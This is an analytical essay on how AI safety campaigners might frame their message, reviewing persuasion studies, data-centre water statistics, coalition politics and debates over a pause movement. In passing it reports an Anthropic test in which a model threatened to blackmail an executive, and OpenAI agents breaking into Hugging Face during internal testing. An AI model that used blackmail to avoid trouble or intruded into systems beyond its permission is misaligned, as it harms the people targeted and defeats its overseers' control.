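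The paper also draws on the Seismic Foundation's survey of June 2025, which covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. When people ranked the world's problems, they put the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They were more worried when the questions were about what AI might do:

| Concern in the 2025 Seismic survey | Share concerned |
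|---|---|
| AI's effect on human relationships | 60% of the public |
| AI's effect on jobs | 57% of the public |
| Their child having a romantic relationship with an AI | 69% of parents |
| Their child becoming friends with an AI | 52% of parents |

Trippenbach and colleagues, citing this survey among others, also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. So when pollsters ask about each danger separately, people seem about as worried about loss of control as about jobs. The gap appears only when people have to choose which message would make them act. Someone may believe that AI could escape control without seeing how a petition would help, while a law that keeps chatbots away from children is easy to imagine.

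The foundation also sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world, to find people who were both worried and politically active. It named one promising group the "Tech-Positive Urbanites". They use AI eagerly, go to protests more than most people, and are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The survey describes their opinions but doesn't show which message would change them.

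People who reject a warning about extinction do not necessarily think it is false. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 and 26% disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up often. The statement is especially open to this objection because it is itself a claim about priorities. A sentence that asked for a safety law, without ranking anything, might have met less resistance, but this is a guess because Rethink Priorities collected objections and did not compare wordings.

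Campaigners also do not have to pick a single theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The firm ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and reports that one sequence worked with all of them. The sequence opened with present problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the breach at Hugging Face, and ended with the catastrophes that might follow.

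This is consistent with the ranking of single messages, because a sentence about extinction may be weak as an opening but work as an ending, once the listener has heard about a real incident. But a dial records approval in the moment, and focus groups are too small and artificial to show how common a reaction is. Without a comparison group that heard the same three parts in another order, it's unclear whether the order mattered or people just liked hearing about the breach.

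### What changes after people read or listen

The clearest sign that a frightening text can change opinions comes from a study of a different question. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers believe about it. In the study, 718 Americans with no background in computer science read neutral articles on language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts used human language, such as saying that nobody understands how the models "think", and the other half referred to the mechanisms behind them. The choice of language made little or no difference to what readers believed.

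The team gave another 97 people a packet they labelled "Doomsday" to check whether reading could change anyone's mind in a single session. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model threatened to blackmail an executive. All participants answered questions on five-point scales before and after reading.

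| What the answers measured | Average change after the Doomsday packet | Average change after the four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How far safety testing can prevent problems | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The result in the first row is the most reliable, because people answered the same question before and after reading. Their opinion of AI worsened, while the opinion of those who read the neutral texts improved slightly.

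In the last row, the Doomsday group surprisingly agreed a little less that humans might lose control after reading about an AI that used blackmail to get out of trouble. Hou and colleagues treat this result as inconclusive. Agreement probably fell because the statements used after the reading differed from those used before, and people may have found the second set harder to agree with. Agreement fell further among people who read the neutral texts, so the Doomsday readers ended up more worried by comparison. This comparison is rough because the researchers analysed the Doomsday group on its own. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, so those results need the same caution.

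Substance mattered more than style, which may reassure campaigners, but this finding comes from participants who were paid $16.50, read three articles and answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Hardly anyone reads a leaflet that carefully. The Doomsday packet is evidence that a long text can alarm people, but it provides very little evidence about slogans.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested much shorter texts in a pilot study. A hundred Americans each spent about three minutes on one of four readings: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI takes its goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of regulation.

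Those figures almost certainly overstate the effect. Wilson asked people how the reading had changed them instead of measuring their views before and after, and most people can guess which answer a researcher is hoping for. Twenty of the hundred participants were his friends and relatives, and he had no control group that read something unrelated. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, but with 25 readers per text the differences could easily be due to chance.

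He also misreads one of his own statistics, taking a Cohen's f of 0.228 as a sign that the readings had a moderate impact on concern. In the test he ran, Cohen's f measures how much results differed between the four texts, not the effect of reading them. He had just failed to establish that the results differed between texts.

Nate Soares, who advocates speaking plainly about AI risk, has tested how his own talk affected an audience's views. In March 2026 he spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would. The audience answered the same questions before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public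 Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) could match both sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people.

The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but the average is a better guide because people had to choose between bands up to 20 points wide, so a few people crossing a boundary could shift the median by a whole band.

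Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits Gabriel Alfour's view that many people haven't heard the argument, but it also fits the possibility that the argument works best on people who don't yet know the replies to it. Ten experts are too few to show which explanation is right.

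The evening has other weaknesses as an experiment. People who go out to hear a talk with that title are unusual. This audience started at 50%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%, though the survey question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. There was no comparison group. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Still, his argument held up through half an hour of objections in front of the audience, so it doesn't seem to depend on hiding them.

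Experts were harder to persuade in another study too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or publications in machine learning and gave each of them one of four texts. Three were a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist who takes the risk seriously; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies. The fourth, a magazine article on AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk, served as the baseline. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but no more than chance could explain, and the texts' effects did not differ reliably.

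Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. He had emailed 1,090 people, and those who replied may have been unusually interested. In this sample, the vivid scenario showed no advantage over the sober texts, and Russell's excerpt got the best reception.

Many of the experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, which refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew less about such ideas tended to be less concerned, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. But the link is weak and could run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to learn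 the vocabulary. Some sceptics plainly understood what they read. One objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, a flaw that clearer prose would have made easier to see.

### Admitting uncertainty and arousing fear

None of these studies compared a hedged warning with a confident one, so campaigners have to rely on research on other subjects. The best-known paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020), reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants read factual claims on subjects such as global warming and immigration, and some versions stated that the figures were uncertain, either in words or with a numerical range.

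People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. That favours hedging with a figure, as Evan Hubinger does, over the vague phrasing that Jacob Coxon accused executives of using.

The comparison has limits. A statistician's range for last year's immigration describes something that has already happened and that others can check. Estimates of p(doom) concern an unprecedented event, and experts disagree widely. Field cites one researcher at 99% and another at practically zero. A range that wide might lead listeners to conclude that nobody knows anything. In addition, the experiments measured trust, and people can trust a speaker without acting on what they hear.

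Researchers have studied frightening messages for much longer. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, messages designed to frighten people shifted their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the typical person who saw one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the people who did not. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

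That is a serious problem for the claim that people dismiss a message because it reminds them of death. If they generally did, warnings about lethal risks should have failed or backfired far more often. Fear appeals also worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when the recommended action was a single act rather than a habit. Asking people to call a legislator before a vote meets both conditions, while "AI will kill us all" doesn't suggest any action.

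Most research on fear appeals is about health, though, where people can usually protect themselves. Someone afraid of cancer can book a screening and know by the end of the month whether it helped, while someone who signs a petition because they fear superintelligence will probably never find out whether it made any difference. Campaigners can give people something to do but can't honestly promise it will work.

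The evidence counts against vague hedges and against frightening people without telling them what they can do, but it doesn't favour either hedging or alarm in general. A message that named the danger, gave a numerical probability and asked for one specific action would fit the general research best, though none of these studies tested that combination on AI.

### From a survey answer to a lasting change of mind

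Campaigners could settle some of these arguments by testing their own material. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) examines how much American political campaigns gain from such testing. It uses the complete archive of a company that tests advertisements, which covers 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, with 617 advertisements and more than half a million respondents. Because the archive includes the failures, the results avoid the common bias that comes from publishing only successes.

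Some advertisements persuaded more people than others, by margins that were small but large enough to matter in a campaign. Common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which advertisements would do best, and a theory that worked in one context often failed in another. This counts against claims that AI messages must always be blunt or must always start with jobs. According to the study, testing mainly benefits campaigns that can afford to show the winning advertisement widely. Testing is therefore another of Scott Alexander's symmetric weapons, and the AI industry can pay for more of it than its critics can.

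Anna Salamon's warning about PR applies here too, but the remedy is simple enough. Test only sentences that you already believe.

The lasting change in opinion is also much smaller than the shift a survey measures. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from the 0.25-point rise that Hoes and Gilardi measured in their third study, treated as if one reader in four had moved up one step on the five-point scale. The other figures are assumptions.

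| Step | Hopeful case | Gloomy case |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive the message | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who read it as carefully as a survey participant | 100,000 (10%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| People who move up one step | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| People who are still there several months later | about 8,300 (a third) | 500 (a tenth) |

Even in the hopeful case, fewer than one recipient in a hundred has changed their mind by the end, and only by a small step, such as from "unlikely" to "not sure". If the campaign had tested several versions and found one that was 50% more effective, the total would rise to about 12,500. That gain is worth having, but the difference between the two columns is far larger and depends entirely on attention and memory, which none of the AI studies measured.

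The same arithmetic applies to the choice between depth and reach. At the Harvard event, 23 more people raised their estimates than lowered them. If a third of that change lasted, the evening produced about eight lasting converts. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but it would take more than a thousand such evenings to match the hopeful case and only about 65 to match the gloomy one. Whether to hold talks or buy advertisements depends partly on how quickly people forget what they read, which the AI studies can't show because they all measured views only on the same day.

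A message can persuade people who then don't act on it. Few of those who tell a researcher that they would contact their representative will do it, and the ones who do may not be those the message moved most. Changing someone's vote is even harder, because the voter has to care about AI more than about whatever else divides the candidates.

Most of these participants also read only one side of the argument, and only once. Real audiences hear about AI every week from companies, campaigners, comedians and family. Hou and colleagues suggest that effects too small to detect in one session might build up with repetition. The effects might also cancel out once opponents reply, and campaigners can't learn from a one-sided experiment what voters will think after hearing both sides.

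## Should campaigns lead with jobs, children and data centres?

Alex McCoy's case for leading with everyday harms depends more on political power than on persuasion, so it is only slightly weaker if slogans rarely change minds for long. He told Transformer that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with "constituencies who can lend their power together". Parents, workers and people living near data centres are already organised or would be easy to organise. It is less clear that an alliance with them would make AI more likely to stay under human control, or that safety advocates can form such an alliance without misleading anyone.

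### Starting from what people already feel

Left-wing organisers have a rule that a campaign should put the people a problem hurts most at its centre. McCoy defends it on practical grounds, arguing that those people will fight hardest. Turnout so far supports him. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. By June, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were fighting some 1,500 planned data centres, according to the Pennsylvania newsroom Spotlight PA (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *AI's water strain includes surging demand from electricity use* (2026) reports that opposition and local restrictions blocked or delayed at least 45 projects, worth nearly $68 billion, between April and June.

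The comparison makes the everyday cause look slightly stronger than it is, because people who oppose a data centre can go to a council meeting and may well win, while there is no local vote on superintelligence. John Sherman, who runs GuardRail Now, thinks people don't need much persuading that superintelligence is bad, but do need persuading "that they can make a difference".

Experiments point the same way. The Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Environmental harms made readers most willing to act and extinction least, with jobs in between. (Jobs came first in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but the environment wasn't among their six themes.)

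Sherman's main fear is extinction, but he says campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer's article describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the eldest wants to leave college and work in construction. None of them belongs to an AI safety group, yet each has a reason to want AI companies under control. Sherman would approach all of them. Such a campaign could also recruit people who reject the arguments that AI could cause extinction and would never join a movement devoted to preventing it.

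Britain offers an encouraging precedent. A coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of the teenager Molly Russell, and the public anger that followed helped to produce the Online Safety Act. The act covers far more than the harm that prompted it, and ministers have since extended it to AI chatbots. But it still regulates what companies show their users, and it would have to be extended much further to cover a laboratory training a superintelligence.

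### Would the popular policies make AI safer?

Voters have been most eager to block data centres, but doing so may do the least for safety. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI and prominently criticises environmental claims about data centres, cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on new data centres in one state would slow AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked projects moved elsewhere. Masley doesn't reproduce the calculation, so the figure deserves little weight, but his explanation is plausible. Companies train their most powerful models at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Most other data centres serve customers, so bans would make AI slower and more expensive for the public while companies kept training stronger models.

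Blocked projects may also go abroad. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a LessWrong post, warns that developers already use the shortage of American sites to justify putting huge numbers of chips in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Its author admits that some people who fear extinction disagree and want to support opposition to data centres. Masley thinks a national moratorium, by contrast, might be good policy if strict export controls came with it.

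He also worries, though he says he is unsure, that a politician who has banned data centres can claim to have done something about AI, and that the next bill, on testing frontier models, may then look unnecessary. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can worry about several harms at once is mildly reassuring, but legislatures are less able to take up several bills at once.

Child-safety laws leave a different gap because they usually cover only products the public can use. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule about what chatbots may say to teenagers wouldn't have applied to them. Independent testing, incident reporting and liability could serve both parents and people who fear an AI takeover, if the law applies before a company releases its model.

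McCoy would reply that all these harms come from companies that answer to no one. That explains job losses better than it explains loss of control. An AI that obeyed a company's every instruction could still put millions of people out of work. But even if an accountable, elected government ran the laboratory and compensated everyone whose job disappeared, it could lose control of the AI if its researchers couldn't make the AI's goals match their own. Accountability would help here only if the government used its power to slow or stop AI development.

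Masley's list of the largest risks includes malicious use, rule by automated processes that people can't follow, extreme concentration of power, and AI systems that override human goals with their own. McCoy's diagnosis fits concentration of power almost perfectly, but it applies least to AI with its own goals, which is the risk most people who fear extinction have in mind.

Even a coalition that starts with the right demands may give some of them up. Anton Leicht fears that if AI safety becomes an "omnicause", a campaign about everybody's worries, existential risk will drop out of whatever law passes. For example, a bill might bar companion chatbots for children, make data centres pay for their own grid connections and require outside tests of the most powerful models. The industry could then offer to stop fighting the first two parts if the sponsor deletes the third. Parents and residents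 would get everything they wanted and the sponsor would get a law, while the safety advocates, who brought the fewest voters, would lose the tests.

Celia Ford answers in Transformer that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so it may need a coalition to be considered at all. Her argument was more convincing in April 2026 than it has been since the autumn, when a bill to ban superintelligence was introduced in Congress. Advocates could ask their partners to promise not to trade away the testing clause, or they could put each demand in a separate bill. Separate bills protect better against such a trade but lose most of the strength the coalition was meant to add.

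### How much water do data centres use?

Water is the hardest issue for a coalition to campaign on honestly, because it alarms people and several of the best-known claims about it are wrong. Gallup found that 46% of Americans worry a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres. Undark (2025) reported that more than 230 environmental groups told Congress in December 2025 that AI and data centres threatened the country's water security, among other things.

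The best-known claim is that every ChatGPT conversation uses a bottle of water. TechRadar's *Data centers, water myths, and what the numbers really say*, written by an employee of a cooling company, traces it to an estimate by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues. A Washington Post analysis made the estimate famous in 2024. Ren has since indicated that about 15 millilitres (a tablespoon) per prompt is closer. Only a third of that is cooling water at the data centre, and most of the rest is used to generate electricity. Google's 2025 figure for a typical Gemini prompt was 0.26 millilitres, but it includes only water used at the data centre.

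Other claims were also wrong or misleading. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, Masley found that Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI* gave water figures that were a thousand times too high. A New York Times headline led many readers to believe that a Meta data centre in Georgia had drained its neighbours' wells. Masley points out in *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use* that the data centre hadn't opened yet and that sediment from its construction had clogged the wells. He adds that Meta wronged those neighbours and that stricter rules should have prevented it.

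Readers need two distinctions to make sense of the national figures. Direct use is the water a data centre uses on site, mainly for cooling, while indirect use is the water power plants need to supply its electricity. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river or aquifer, and consumption is the part that doesn't return, usually because it evaporates.

The standard estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is that American data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023 and that power plants consumed another 211 billion to supply them with electricity, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. ITIF warns that the estimate may need adjusting, partly because it omits electricity that data centres generate for themselves.

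In *The AI water issue is fake*, Masley estimates that data centres account for 0.2% of the freshwater Americans consume. Dividing the laboratory's figure by his national total gives nearly 0.5%. He assumes that power plants account for about four-fifths of data centres' water use, while the laboratory's figures imply more than nine-tenths. Half a percent is still small, and most of it supported the ordinary internet, since AI used only about a fifth of data centres' electricity at the time.

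A far more frightening figure appeared in August 2026, when Ceres, a sustainable-investment non-profit, estimated that data centres in just seven states needed 3.4 trillion gallons of freshwater in 2024 for their electricity, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*. Bloomberg Law covered the estimate under the headline *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026). By September, the summary of Amir's *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (2026) said that data centres "consume" the same volume.

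But Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* says Ceres studied water withdrawals, and power plants return most of the water they withdraw. If data centres in seven states had consumed 3.4 trillion gallons, they would account for about 7% of all the freshwater the country consumes. The Los Angeles Times nevertheless gives a single range for indirect use, from the laboratory's 211 billion gallons to a national estimate of 4 trillion based on Ceres's work. A reader would think experts disagree almost twentyfold about one quantity, but the two figures probably measure different things.

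The mistake is easy to make. Masley himself counted the steel industry's water withdrawals as consumption in a chart he has since marked as wrong.

The two sides' forecasts of data-centre water use are much closer than their language suggests. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) calls public concern "well-founded" and projects that on-site consumption will reach 60 to 110 billion gallons a year by 2030. Masley, who calls the issue fake, expects about 55 billion.

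| What the figure counts | Gallons a year | Share of US freshwater consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed on site by US data centres, 2023 (ITIF, citing Lawrence Berkeley) | 17.4 billion | 0.04% |
| Consumed by power plants to supply them, 2023 (ITIF, citing Lawrence Berkeley) | 211 billion | 0.4% |
| Consumed on site in 2030, forecast (Masley) | 55 billion | 0.1% |
| Consumed on site in 2030, forecast (Water Foundation) | 60–110 billion | 0.1–0.2% |
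| Withdrawn by power plants for data centres in seven states, 2024 (Latitude Media, citing Ceres) | 3.4 trillion | Not comparable |

The shares use Masley's total of 132 billion gallons a day for the whole country.

Data centres' share of national water use won't reassure people in a dry town, though. According to a Brookings (2026) podcast, a typical data centre uses about 300,000 gallons of water a day, as much as a thousand households, and a large one can use as much as a town of up to 50,000 people. The Water Foundation says two-thirds of the data centres built since 2022 are in places already short of water.

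The strongest argument for concern is about peak demand rather than annual totals. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Wierman and Ren (2026) argue that data centres need the most water on the hottest days of the year, when many communities have none to spare. An operator who can't get enough may switch to dry cooling, which needs more electricity at a time when air conditioning is already raising demand. Ren also produced the early estimate behind the bottle-of-water claim.

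Data centres' water use in Arizona can look large or small depending on the comparison a campaigner picks. Bloomberg's analysts expect projects now under construction to push data centres' on-site water demand in the state to 5 billion gallons a year, more than five times an estimate for 2025. That equals 4.5% of the water that the city of Phoenix produces, about 0.6% of the water used in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and about a sixth of what the county's golf courses use. An opponent can accurately quote the Phoenix figure, and a developer the two county figures.

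Masley accepts that data centres can strain local water supplies. He found one place, Newton County in Georgia, where they seem to have helped raise water costs. The county's water authority names a second Meta campus as one reason it had to speed up its investment. So his title, "The AI water issue is fake", is itself a simplified message that overstates his view.

Adshead (2026) reports in *Data dive* that an official body, Britain's Government Digital Sustainability Alliance, also warned of a massive water shortfall that its own dataset doesn't support.

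### Should safety advocates correct their allies?

Masley knows of no AI safety group that uses the false water statistics, and most groups will patiently explain what is wrong with them to anyone who asks. No one senior in the field has asked him to keep quiet. The disagreement is over whether people who want to slow AI down should volunteer these corrections in public, as he does.

Some organisers think the corrections do more harm than good. When an educated outsider tells residents who distrust a company that their figures are wrong again, they may conclude that safety advocates are on the company's side. The industry encourages that impression. Undark reports that the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, compared data centres favourably with golf courses in an opinion article and approvingly shared one of Masley's posts. The former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who co-wrote the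 article, was promoting a data centre in Arizona at the time. A reader who fully agreed with Masley's figures warned him that he didn't understand how people outside his circle saw him, and pointed out that a foundation linked to effective altruism pays for his writing.

Corrections may also change few minds. According to *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, the water scare is a moral panic but only a symptom, and people mostly oppose data centres because they distrust AI, big technology companies and big money. They don't believe developers who promise cooling systems that use hardly any water. Gallup's figures fit this explanation, since 71% of Americans oppose a data centre in their area and only 53% oppose a nuclear power plant.

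Masley reads the polls differently. He argues that if data centres were a stand-in for technology companies, Americans would dislike the companies about as much, yet they are mostly positive about the big firms that build data centres when pollsters name them. He thinks people object to the buildings because of what they believe the buildings do. If he is right, accurate figures could change people's position, but if the LessWrong post is right, the figures will annoy people without reducing their opposition.

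Both may be partly right. Fortune (2026) reports that in a survey of 6,872 registered voters, 67% gave rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centres, 59% complained that the gains would go to corporations, and about half worried about the local environment. People usually take this to mean that correcting the false water figures is pointless, and it also means that campaigners could drop them and keep most of their supporters.

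Masley's best reply is that the myth undermines the larger argument. It is hard to believe both that a prompt wastes a shocking amount of water for nothing and that the same technology may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity. He kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they thought it was terrible for the environment, so they hadn't seen how quickly the models were improving. The water claim led those people away from the conclusion Sherman wants them to reach.

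He also argues that people who make an extraordinary claim about the future must be careful about claims that anyone can look up. A senator's aide can check a figure for data centre water use in an afternoon but can't check p(doom), so she is likely to judge the p(doom) estimate by whether the water figure was right. A movement that recruits with bad statistics will also attract people who don't mind bad statistics.

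Nobody has measured how much goodwill the corrections lose or how much credibility they gain, so each side is guessing. Masley also thinks that most communities would welcome data centres if they knew the full costs and benefits, and he calls the politics of the backlash illiberal. These opinions, rather than the corrections, probably lose him some of the goodwill he is accused of wasting. A resident could accept everything he says about water and still not want the building, because of the noise, the electricity bill or who profits. An advocate could tell a residents' group that the bottle-of-water figure is wrong and that a better question for the council is what the developer's peak demand will be in August.

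A safety group that shares a video of other people making false claims spreads those claims as much as if it had made them itself. Masley accuses More Perfect Union, a campaigning video outlet, of stringing together local people's false claims about distant data centres so that it can say it is only sharing what they believe.

### When is it honest to lead with another concern?

An advocate who fears extinction can honestly open with jobs, children or water use as long as she really cares about that issue, what she says about it is true, and she doesn't hide her larger worry.

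A campaigner can meet the first condition without leading with her greatest concern. A parent who fears both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a superintelligence that kills everyone can campaign sincerely on the chatbot. One way to check her sincerity is to ask whether she would still care about the chatbot if she learned that AI posed no risk of extinction.

An accurate campaign can't claim that each question to an AI uses a bottle of water, but it can still say plenty about data centres. A leaflet might read: "This data centre could use as much water as a thousand homes. Ask the company how much it will need on the hottest day, and who will pay for the pipes." Fewer people would share that than the bottle claim, but a council could act on it.

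The third condition is harder, because nobody can state every belief in every leaflet. A useful test is whether an advocate would still object if the developer fixed the problem she raised. Suppose she tells a council that she opposes a data centre because of its water use, and the developer offers a cooling system that uses almost none. If she would still object because she thinks the site will help to train a dangerous AI, the council has been negotiating over the wrong thing, and she should have told it about that concern before the developer paid for a redesign. If she would drop her objection, she has hidden nothing that mattered to the decision.

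The residents beside her may not pass this test either. Many would go on objecting after the water problem was solved, and they may not know exactly why they oppose the project. But residents who are unsure of their motives aren't deceiving the council the way someone with a private strategy is.

Political opponents look for strategies that campaigns keep private. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Humans First, the group where McCoy works, of being a covert effort by effective altruists to turn conservatives against the AI industry. A Humans First member who is both a conservative and an effective altruist called this a misrepresentation. Openness won't prevent such accusations, but it makes them easier to answer. Sherman says in interviews that extinction is his main fear, so nobody can reveal it as a hidden motive.

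At a council meeting, a campaigner might make the whole disclosure in two sentences: "I'm here about the water, and I'd like the peak figures before you vote. I also work for a group that thinks the most powerful AI could kill us all, and I'd have concerns about this site even if it used no water." Some residents may distance themselves from her, but they would probably have found out anyway once somebody searched for her name.

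## Would a mass movement help or harm the cause?

Leicht thinks a popular movement for AI safety would do more harm than good, partly because the founders of a movement big enough to worry politicians couldn't answer for the motives of most members, who would be strangers to them. He made this argument in September 2025, two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. A year of protests, an election and a surge of public alarm have since tested parts of his argument.

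### Why Leicht opposes a movement

His argument has five steps:

1. A crowd needs simple demands that stay the same. People join a movement out of vague sympathy with its ideas, but they judge it by whether it wins the specific things it asked for.
2. Useful AI policy keeps changing, because the technology does. A movement founded on stopping AI at the level of GPT-4, or on regulating every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, would by now be asking for something unworkable.
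3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Leaders who want to change a demand therefore have nothing to show their followers, who may take the change for a betrayal.
4. More popular causes, such as hostility to big companies or worry about the environment, then take the movement over, because they offer its members clearer goals.
5. Meanwhile, money spent on organising makes the real public support for regulation look fake, and politicians start to ignore it.

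Leicht contrasts AI with road safety, where campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show everyone why. AI safety has no such count, and campaigners may mistake a defeat for a victory. If companies stop releasing their strongest models and only use them internally, the public will see fewer alarming products while the danger keeps growing.

Leicht's example of a successful mass movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people who disliked the EU for many different reasons behind a single demand. He doubts that anyone could have turned them towards another goal, and cites the weak results of the anti-EU party UKIP in the years after the referendum. One of his readers disagreed, pointing out that less than a decade later Nigel Farage has reassembled the same coalition by telling it that elites thwarted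 Brexit. So a populist movement can change its demands, provided they grow and somebody else takes the blame. The reader thought this strengthened Leicht's conclusion, since demands that grow this way seldom make good policy. In a movement to pause AI, the elites it blamed could be AI safety experts.

Much of the argument against a mass movement depends on the claim that no single demand stays useful for long. A movement with a demand that stayed useful would never have to explain why it had changed its demand, and its members would have less reason to drift towards other causes. Leicht's worry that the support could look fake would still apply.

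### Can one demand last?

In 2023, Holly Elmore proposed that campaigners demand a worldwide, indefinite pause on developing the most powerful models until it is safe to continue. She argued that they should tell legislators what a law must achieve and let them work out the clauses. "Align AI" would confuse most people and "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, but "Pause AI" is hard to misunderstand in a harmful way. The demand also isn't tied to a particular model or amount of computation, so it doesn't go out of date as the demand for a six-month pause at the level of GPT-4 did.

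Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore* says her group, PauseAI US, wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and development can continue safely. Felix De Simone, an organiser there, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its solution. The Leave campaign likewise united people with different worries behind leaving the EU. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as that and was pursuing only modest ones, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. That was true of most policy organisations, but PauseAI had been asking for something at least as ambitious for two years.

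Leicht has a better objection to the demand itself. In an August 2026 interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he asked what exactly people wanted to pause. An office worker who fears for her job wants companies to stop selling AI agents that could replace her. Companies could do that and still build stronger models for their own use. Internal use also carries risks, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. A pause on sales would therefore give the worker what she wanted but do little or nothing for a fellow marcher who fears extinction.

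Leicht also thinks an indefinite pause would be bad policy. He argues that it would crash the stock market, so no government would agree to it, and that it would give China time to build up its chip industry while the United States gave up its lead in AI. Elmore admits that if researchers keep finding better ways to train models during a pause that limits computing power, the first big training run afterwards could produce a sudden leap in capabilities, but she thinks the extra time for safety research is worth that risk. If Leicht is right that a pause is bad policy, a lasting public demand for one is a danger, because people who have marched for it for years won't easily accept a better idea.

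Stop the AI Race, a protest group founded by Michaël Trazzi, has already changed its demand. In the summer of 2026 it wanted the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he joined its July march because this demand was clear and achievable, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. By November the group wanted the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. One protester, a former software engineer, said that if the United States alone slowed down, China would take the lead.

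A reporter for the news agency AFP attended the November rally and mentioned nobody who felt betrayed. But the new demand is more ambitious than the old one, and activists rarely resent a leader who asks for more. It would be a harder test of Leicht's prediction if Trazzi told his supporters to settle for a law on incident reports.

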